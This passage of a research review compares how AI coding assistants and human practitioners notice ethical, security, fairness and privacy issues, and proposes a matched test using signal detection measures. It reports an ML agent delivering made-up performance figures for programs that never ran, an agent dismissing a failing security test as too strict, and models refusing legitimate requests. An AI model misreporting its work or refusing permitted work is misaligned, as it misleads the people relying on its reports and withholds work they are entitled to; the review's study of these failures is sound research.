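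The models were selective about which columns they kept. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89.1 percent of the sensitive attributes but only 11 percent of the useless ones. A general instruction to avoid biased code made little difference. Forbidding sensitive attributes and asking the model to think step by step worked best, but the pipelines still used these attributes more often than the explicit rules did.

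Using a sensitive attribute is not always a mistake, however, and leaving it out does not guarantee fairness, because other columns can reveal the same information. Leaving an attribute out can even make a prediction less fair. Suppose, with invented figures, that among people with a certain criminal record, 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women reoffend, and that 80 percent of the people with this record are men. A model that ignores sex will predict the same risk for everyone:

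predicted risk = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

It will overstate the women's risk by 16 points and understate the men's by 4, so a judge who relied on it would treat women as far more dangerous than they are.

Bui and colleagues accept that these attributes can have legitimate uses and that their measure captures only a risk of discrimination, but they argue that using a sensitive attribute in such a decision requires explicit justification. They checked a sample of the generated code by hand and found that the models always used the sensitive attributes as ordinary inputs, with no step to test or correct for unfairness. That omission is stronger evidence of a missed issue than the 87.7 percent figure. Some attributes on the sensitive list are also debatable, such as age when predicting health insurance charges.

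Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested how the code uses such attributes. They had GPT-4o write decision rules, then changed one attribute of each person and kept the rest the same. They called a rule biased if this changed the decision for more than about a tenth of the people.

When GPT-4o had to use every attribute in a credit-scoring task, 62 percent of its rules were biased by sex. When it could choose the attributes it considered essential, the share biased by sex fell to 21 percent, but the share biased by age rose from 85 to 94 percent. In an income-prediction task, none of the rules were biased by race, while 93 percent were biased by marital status and 99 percent by age. GPT-4o apparently avoided the best-known kind of discrimination and overlooked others. The engineers in Boyd's study also raised the most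 publicized issue more often than the rest.

None of these results can be set against a human rate, because the study of published Kaggle models doesn't provide one.

### Machine-learning agents told to be fair

Some AI agents do a data scientist's whole job, writing the code for a prediction model, running it and trying to improve the results. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) gave two such agents more than 17,000 images of skin conditions, most of them labeled with the patient's skin tone. The agents were AIDE, which used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and Amazon's MLZero, which used GPT-4.1.

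The researchers posed as a dermatologist who needed a model to recognize skin cancer. They used four versions of the request, each more explicit about fairness than the last, and ran each version seven times per agent.

| Request | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the images | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input in about half the runs, with no fairness step |
| Also "be fair towards skin tone" | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input, and gave extra weight to some diagnoses regardless of skin tone |
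| Also minimize the accuracy gap between light and dark skin | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in 3 of 7 runs | Much the same, but reported accuracy by skin tone in 2 of 7 runs |
| Also consider these methods | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in 7 of 7 runs | Gave extra weight to some skin tones in 2 of 7 runs |

AIDE's first two rows show why leaving out a sensitive attribute is a poor test of fairness. Because its code never used the skin-tone column, it would have passed Bui and colleagues' test but could not have checked whether the model missed more cancers on dark skin.

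The explicit requests changed the code but did not make the predictions fairer. Richter and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The agents' models were often close to 50 percent for the darkest skin. Giving more weight to a few images can't help much if the model has learned nothing useful from them. A pipeline written by experts, with duplicate and poor images removed, had a much smaller gap between skin tones.

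These agents mostly took no relevant step when the request was vague, and the steps they took after a precise request didn't work. Cowgill's engineers had similar trouble when they received technical advice about skewed data. The experiment on the agents covers only one medical task, and OpenAI's newer models may do better.

Richter and colleagues also found a bug that prevented many of AIDE's programs from running. In some of these cases, AIDE still delivered a report with made-up performance figures. A dermatologist reading only the report would have had no reason to doubt that the model had been tested. The researchers fixed the bug before their main experiment.

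### Security that nobody asked for

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents working alone, whereas people guided the AI assistants in the password-storage studies. The researchers removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had agents write it again. They removed code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, which made 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

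The researchers tested six models from 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Between 74 and 91 percent of their solutions worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, at 25.1 percent. The other models ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature for importing data from uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they revealed and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But it read the files with a software library's default settings, which let an attacker's file create objects inside the program, so it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe setting, which, like hashing a password, required very little code.

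Each task comes from a place where human developers had left a vulnerability, and the researchers favored complicated cases, so the 25 percent does not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. The original developers would have scored zero, because the tasks were built from their mistakes. Because the tasks were selected this way, the result also isn't comparable with the 19 percent of freelancers who hashed passwords without being told to.

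Wu and colleagues then repeated all the tasks with four of the models and added one sentence asking for secure code. The last column divides the first figure by the second, to show how much of what a model could do with a reminder it also did without one:

| Model | No mention of security | Reminder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 56% |
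| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 94% |

A high ratio is not necessarily a good sign. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well without the reminder as with it because the reminder hardly helped. Even GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of the tasks with the reminder, so a reminder does not replace testing the code.

The models also protected against some weaknesses far more often than others. They avoided memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, in 34 percent of attempts, but avoided revealing private information in only 0.7 percent (one attempt in 144). The reminder hardly changed this. A programmer can see from the code alone that a list needs a length check, but has to think about who will use the software to decide which data to withhold.

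Giving an agent specific security requirements may work better than a general reminder. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a selection of written security requirements for each of 59 programming tasks. The share of solutions that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 percent. The requirements came from a general manual rather than from the tests, but Farinha wrote the manual himself, and a language model judged the results.

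In a second experiment, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 requirements for 28 web applications and tested the results with real attacks. Among the applications that worked, the share that withstood every attack rose from 65 to 86 percent. But fewer applications worked, and the share that was both secure and working did not improve significantly in either experiment. One application failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters, which a client might want, and the test used "pass1".

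*PRECEPT* (2026) describes a related method, in which coding agents receive security principles that change as the agents gain experience. With this method, the recurrence of flaws in new sessions fell from 26.7 to 11.5 percent.

### Privacy

There is less research on privacy. Chen and colleagues found that over 66 percent of the generated membership forms and 51 percent of the forms for creating an account did not explain what would happen to people's personal information. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a real website might put the explanation elsewhere on the page. But the forms collected details such as email addresses, and a developer who pasted a form into a website would have to remember to add the notice.

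*Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), a study of whether Android apps collect more personal data than they need, argues that AI assistants could spread risky patterns when developers check only whether the code works. It also suggests that explicit privacy rules in the prompt could help developers comply with the law. Both claims are plausible, but the study didn't measure either. A direct test would be to ask an assistant to build something like a flashlight app, list the user's location among the available data, and record whether the assistant's code collects it.

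### Imitation of human work

The simplest explanation for the resemblance is that assistants imitate the work they learned from or find in front of them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents imitate the existing code in a project. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to replace it. Each task came in two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was insecure.

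One experiment tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 on 20 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except that similar existing code was secure in one and insecure in the other. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure, which is strong evidence that the agents followed it. Instructions to be careful reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

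The effect was much smaller when three of the models wrote a new web application alongside existing ones that it did not depend on. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percent, compared with having no existing applications. Existing applications with flaws that could not occur in the new one made little difference, which suggests that the agents copied particular patterns.

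Showing that assistants imitate their training data is harder, because it would require training a model on different examples. Wu and colleagues had security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This is fairly direct evidence of imitation, but only for published projects that the models had evidently seen.

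The dark patterns fit less well with the idea that the models simply copied typical shops. Chen and colleagues compared their generated components with about 11,000 online shops that Arunesh Mathur and colleagues had studied in 2019. Social pressure and false urgency made up 91 percent of the dark patterns in the human-made shops but 14 percent of those in the components. Interface interference made up 5.6 percent in the shops and 63.2 percent in the components. However, Mathur's team searched mainly for suspicious text, so it would have missed most uses of color, and a single component has less room for fake reviews than a whole page.

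### Obedience to the stated goal

An assistant may also leave something out because nobody asked for it. Kimi K3 tended to treat the specification as a complete list of what to do. When one of its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. Many freelancers in the password study also left it to the client to ask for security.

The clearest experimental evidence is the effect of business goals on dark patterns. But more than half of the components had a dark pattern even when the prompt mentioned no one's interests, so these goals can explain only part of the problem. In the credit-scoring task, telling GPT-4o to use every attribute made it rely on sex more often, but it still used age when it could choose which attributes to use.

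AIDE did not follow a request to be fair, which obedience also fails to explain. The request apparently had less influence than the software's built-in goal, which is to find the program with the most accurate predictions. Fairness does not count toward a program's score unless the agent adds it.

### Knowledge that goes unused

Assistants can often recognize a problem in code that they have just written. When Sun and colleagues showed agents their own insecure solutions and asked them to look for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9 percent of cases. The agents had been prompted to look, much like the designers who answered after hearing about dark patterns. The researchers tested only insecure code, so they did not measure how often agents raise false alarms.

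When the researchers asked the agents to explain their choices, the agents attributed them to other code in the project in 76.5 percent of cases. These explanations agree with the experiment, but a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its output, so the comparison between secure and insecure projects is better evidence.

Bui and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and use. When models checked code for sensitive attributes, they were about equally accurate for machine-learning pipelines and explicit rules. But when the models wrote code, they used these attributes far more often in pipelines than in rules. Their ability to recognize sensitive attributes therefore can't explain this difference.

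Evidence from reminders is more ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code nearly twice as often after a one-sentence reminder about security, so it clearly had abilities it had not used. But the reminder also changed the assignment. An assistant that considered security both times but did only what it was asked would show the same improvement. To tell whether an assistant overlooked security or considered it without acting, researchers could ask what the client should know before using the code, without mentioning security. An assistant that then described the vulnerability would have had the relevant knowledge without being told to protect the software.

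Lack of effort is less likely to explain insecure code from AI assistants than from people, who may skip security to meet a deadline or because the fee is low. Wu and colleagues found that for most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as working but insecure ones, and the models that took the most steps were not the most secure. Kimi K3 checked its archive import extensively, but only tested whether the feature worked.

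## How to compare people and AI models fairly

Most experiments on AI-written code and designs did not have people do the same task under the same conditions. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models directly, but on everyday moral dilemmas instead of professional work. Lay people and six language models from 2024 and early 2025 read short vignettes, named up to five morally relevant features of each and recommended what the main character should do.

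### Dilemmas with and without clues

For their first experiment, the researchers took 12 vignettes from earlier studies. Most of these state the dilemma openly. In one, a company sends a popular tech reviewer a product that could harm users, and the question is whether she should criticize it in public or stay silent.

The second experiment used 12 new vignettes with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. One is about Marcus, an unemployed software engineer with two children and a sick partner. A company offers him a job building face recognition, which he knows governments could buy to track dissidents. The irrelevant details include the polished concrete floors and the smell of coffee.

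In each experiment, nearly 600 people recruited online compared answers two at a time and chose the one that better identified the morally important features. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a coefficient, β. With the human answer fixed at zero,

probability that a model's answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a coefficient of −0.35 on the new vignettes, so its answer would beat the human one in 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.35) = 41 percent of pairings. The table converts all the statistically significant coefficients in this way:

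| Model | Wins against the human answer, published vignettes | Wins, new vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

All six models matched or beat people on the published vignettes, but three of them did worse on the new ones. The gaps were modest, and on the new vignettes the models were still about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

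The human answers used in the comparison were better than typical human answers. Four to six people responded to each vignette and the researchers picked the best response, but they used each model's first response. If response quality is normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The models' success in the first experiment is therefore more impressive than it looks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have matched an average person in the second.

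Twelve professional philosophers also responded to the new vignettes, and the raters did not significantly prefer their answers to those of lay people. But the researchers had only three philosophers' responses per vignette to choose from, and the raters were members of the public, who may not value what philosophers are good at.

The models may have done worse for reasons other than the irrelevant detail. The published vignettes could have been in their training data, and the second experiment also had different dilemmas, human answers and raters. A cleaner test would present the same dilemma with and without the added detail.

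### Whether irrelevant detail distracts newer models

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 dilemmas written by GPT-5.4. The models listed the morally relevant features of each dilemma. They then repeated the task with irrelevant details added to the text, or with an unrelated emotional story or chat before it.

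In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and type of distraction, the additions significantly changed how many features the models listed. They had much less effect on what the features were about. The researchers used another model to convert each feature into numbers that represent its meaning, found the closest match in the other version's list and averaged the similarity. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated dilemmas.

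This is good evidence that irrelevant detail doesn't completely derail current models, but a high score doesn't mean a model found the right features. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic list every time would score perfectly. So would a model that overlooked the same issue in both versions.

The average can also hide a single missed issue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model lists five features of the original dilemma but misses one in the distracting version. If the other four match at 0.95 and the missing one's closest match is 0.60, the average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.88, higher than any of the eight models' averages. The researchers also combined three responses per version, so a model had three chances to mention each feature.

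Shaw, Hahn and colleagues found larger effects in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). They placed short texts or pictures unrelated to the case, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, like whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by an average of 30 percentage points. Unpleasant texts also raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong by 48 points.

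These results don't contradict MORPH-1K, because Shaw and colleagues measured choices and verdicts, not the features a model names. A model can name the same features after reading about a foul smell and still weigh them differently. Shaw and colleagues also tested mostly small models, and the effects were weaker for the more capable GPT-4.1. When MORPH-1K tested a tiny model, its lists changed far more than those of the eight main models, in some conditions as much as if the dilemmas had been unrelated.

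The 2025 comparison with people addresses a different question. MORPH-1K compares each model with itself, so a model can be perfectly consistent and still identify fewer ethical issues than a person would.

None of the three studies measured unprompted noticing. In the first two, the researchers asked for morally relevant features, and in the third they supplied the possible actions or verdicts. To measure unprompted noticing with Marcus's story, a researcher could ask an assistant to help write Marcus's letter accepting the job, then check whether the assistant mentions the dissidents.

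### Why a noticing rate needs a false-alarm rate

An assistant that attached the same twenty ethical concerns to every answer would find most planted issues without examining the task. To detect this, researchers need to count false alarms on control tasks that contain no ethical issue. Most of the human figures don't include such a count. Boyd's engineers all worked on a project with four planted issues, and Karcher's 63 percent covers only the cases that had an issue.

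Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines both rates into one measure of how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of task:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the noticing rate on tasks with an issue. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who flags clean tasks as often as problematic ones has a d′ of zero.

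A second measure, the criterion, describes how reluctant someone is to flag anything:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Person | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 33% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 40% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.44 | 0.84 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −2.05 | −0.25 |
| d′ | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| c | 1.25 | −0.29 |

The person is better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but has less than half the assistant's hit rate because they speak up less often. If the assistant raised its threshold for flagging until it flagged only 2 percent of clean tasks, and its d′ stayed the same, its hit rate would fall to about 17 percent, half the person's.

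But a higher d′ doesn't automatically make the person more useful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects have an ethical issue. The person would catch 33 of them and raise 18 false alarms, while the assistant would catch 80 and raise 360. The assistant would raise 342 more false alarms to catch 47 more issues, or about seven per additional issue. The assistant is more useful if a missed issue could send an innocent shopper to jail and a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss, unless people get so used to false alarms that they stop reading the warnings.

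Real models also differ in this way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of whether models use a software tool at the right times. Two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often without need.

Instructions can change the criterion without improving d′. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different general instructions. More explicit instructions made the models more willing to refuse (c fell from 0.51 to 0.36), but d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). A reminder about ethics might raise engineers' noticing rate only by making them quicker to object to everything. Boyd's experiment with datasheets can't rule this out,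 because nobody received a datasheet for a project without ethical issues.

The value of z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 100 percent, which is a problem because a careful person may raise no false alarms. Gupta and Tanwisuth handle this by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of tasks. Someone with no false alarms in 20 clean tasks would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 21 = 2.4 percent. With so few tasks, d′ is only a rough estimate.

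### A matched test

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and machines the same tasks, choosing deliberately between novices and experts, and reporting false alarms as well as accuracy. They also warn that people get tired and machines don't. For ethical issues in technical work, a matched test could go as follows:

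1. Give the practitioners and the assistant the same brief, materials and software, without mentioning ethics. For the jewelry project, both would get the chain's brief and the photographs.
2. Plant the same issues for everyone, after checking with people outside the study that they really consider them issues.
3. Include clean control tasks that differ from the others only in the planted issue. In a clean version of the jewelry project, the people in the photographs have agreed to this use of their faces.
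4. Use the three stages of Boyd's funnel interview, and save the finished plan before the first question, so that nobody can add a warning afterwards.
5. Have the same scorers judge every answer without knowing whether a person or an assistant produced it.
6. Count separately whether participants noticed an issue, told the client about it and fixed it.

Small differences in how people and models are tested can decide the result of a comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often receive instructions and practice trials while models get neither. If engineers get a practice task, the AI assistant should get one too. In experiments reported in *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options shifted models' criterion (their bias toward one answer) by 0.78 on average but their d′ (their ability to tell cases apart) by only 0.16, so even a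 change in layout could make an assistant look more or less alert to ethical issues.

The check in the second step matters because people disagree about ethics. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer questions from nine tests that researchers use on AI models. Their answers matched the official ones 88 percent of the time for simple ethical questions, but only 72 percent for questions about whether an action was morally permissible. If a quarter of practitioners don't consider a planted issue a problem, we shouldn't expect all of them to notice it.

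The control tasks can follow the design of *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), which started from the ethics codes of 15 Russian professions, including those of auditors, notaries and physicians. A language model wrote 3,433 requests that would lead a professional to break the relevant code, each paired with a legitimate request in the same setting. In a test with 279 of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the problematic requests (67 percent) and 7 of the legitimate ones (2.5 percent). This gives a d′ of about 2.4 for refusing, which is a more drastic response than pointing out an issue.

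Clean tasks also need checking. Nobody had checked the legitimate requests against the codes, and for a quarter of those requests, at least one of the 14 model versions gave an answer that the automated judge considered a violation. Some refusals that look like false alarms may therefore have been justified. In a matched test, each participant should see only one version of a project, since seeing both would reveal the issue.

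Scorers may recognize a model's answers by their style. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or having people rephrase the model's. Rephrasing could accidentally add or remove a concern, so someone would have to compare the versions. A length limit would keep models from scoring higher by writing long lists. Scorers should also require each concern to be tied to the facts of the project, so that "shoppers won't know about the cameras at eye level" would count but "consider privacy" would not.

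### Noticing, saying and fixing

The last step is to record separately whether someone notices an issue, says so, and fixes it, since a single score would mix these up. For example, an engineer who mutters about hidden cameras while working has noticed the issue. One who warns the client in the plan has said so, and one who adds a door sign to the plan without comment has fixed it.

Anichkov and colleagues found that AI models often warn about a problem without fixing it. Of the 551 answers to the problematic requests in which a model warned but did not refuse, 400 (73 percent) still contained text that broke the code. Two Qwen models refused only about half as often when they could reason before answering. Of the 44 requests they no longer refused, they fulfilled 19 without breaking the code, and in another 21 cases they warned about the problem but still broke the code. Counting only refusals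 might have led researchers to conclude that reasoning made these models less able to recognize a problem.

Researchers can easily compare how often engineers and AI assistants mention or fix ethical issues, because the evidence is in the finished plans. Noticing is harder to compare, because neither thinking aloud nor displayed reasoning reliably shows what an engineer or assistant noticed. Counting an engineer's spoken remarks but only an assistant's final text would favor the engineer. Researchers should therefore mainly compare the finished plans and treat spoken remarks and displayed reasoning as additional evidence.

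Running one assistant 500 times on the jewelry project shows how much its answers vary on that project, which is not equivalent to testing 500 engineers. A general claim about assistants or engineers requires many different projects. These should be new, because an assistant's training data may include accounts of Boyd's experiment.

People may also use AI without telling the researchers. In the MORPH-1K paper, Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which up to 45 percent of survey responses involved AI. Researchers could observe participants, as Boyd did with screen recordings, and add a third group who openly work with an AI assistant. That group would work most like many practitioners do now.

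Readers need to know who the human participants were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. Studies of ethical issues could follow the same rules.

### Which human standard to use

Even a perfectly matched test doesn't settle which people an assistant should have to match. A company that wants to hand over a task can sensibly use the average practitioner as the standard, because the comparison shows whether its users would be better or worse off than before. But that standard is low, since an assistant that only matched the engineers in Boyd's study who had no datasheet would raise no ethical issue in two projects out of three. Its omissions could also do more damage than an engineer's,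 because it might leave out the same safeguard in thousands of products, while engineers at different companies presumably overlook different things.

An AI model can match people's average score while making different mistakes. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which is as good as people's, from human-like performance, which has the same pattern of errors. Suppose an engineer and an AI assistant each notice a third of the issues. Together they could find two thirds if they notice entirely different issues, but they gain nothing from working together if they notice the same ones. Researchers should therefore report which issues people and models each missed, as well as how many.

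Comparing an assistant with the best practitioners makes sense if its mistakes will affect many people. The assistant has also probably read far more about ethics than any engineer, so there is little reason to excuse its ignorance of an issue. But it is hard to tell who the best practitioners are. The top scorer among 12 engineers on a single project may just have been lucky, so researchers should select the best on one set of projects and compare them with the assistant on another. The philosophers' results suggest that qualifications aren't a reliable way to identify the best people. And if researchers pick the best human answer to each question, as in the 2025 experiments, they are comparing the assistant with a composite that may be better than any real person.

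*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that researchers accept that a knowledgeable student can fail an exam because of anxiety, but seldom consider that a model might fail a test despite having the ability being tested. An AI assistant that misses an issue during the work but names it when asked should get the same benefit of the doubt as an engineer who does the same.

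A team with a review process is often a more realistic standard, since companies rarely release a product that only one person has looked at. If three engineers each had a one-in-three chance of noticing an issue, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them would notice it is

1 − (2/3)³ = 70%

Real teams would probably do worse than this. Colleagues with similar training tend to overlook the same things, and the one who notices may keep quiet or lose the argument. A fair comparison with a whole team would also include a review of the assistant's first draft, preferably by a different model, because the same model may miss the same issue every time. False alarms also add up. If each engineer flags 2 percent of clean projects, three together would flag about 6 percent.

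The three human standards become more lenient if people get worse at noticing ethical issues, whereas a professional code does not. Shoppers have the same interest in knowing about hidden cameras whether or not engineers usually think of the issue, and a code gives scorers a written rule to apply. But codes cover only part of what matters, and many of their clauses are hard to test. Anichkov and colleagues examined 745 clauses and found only 155 (21 percent) that a piece of text could violate, and many of the others stated no rule.

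A code also can't show whether an assistant is better or worse than the people it might replace, and Anichkov and colleagues didn't give their requests to human professionals. The most informative test would use projects planted with issues from a code and issues that practitioners and affected people consider important. Individual practitioners, teams whose work is reviewed, and assistants would all do the same projects. A company could then see whether an assistant would do better than its current staff, and a regulator could see whether either was good enough.
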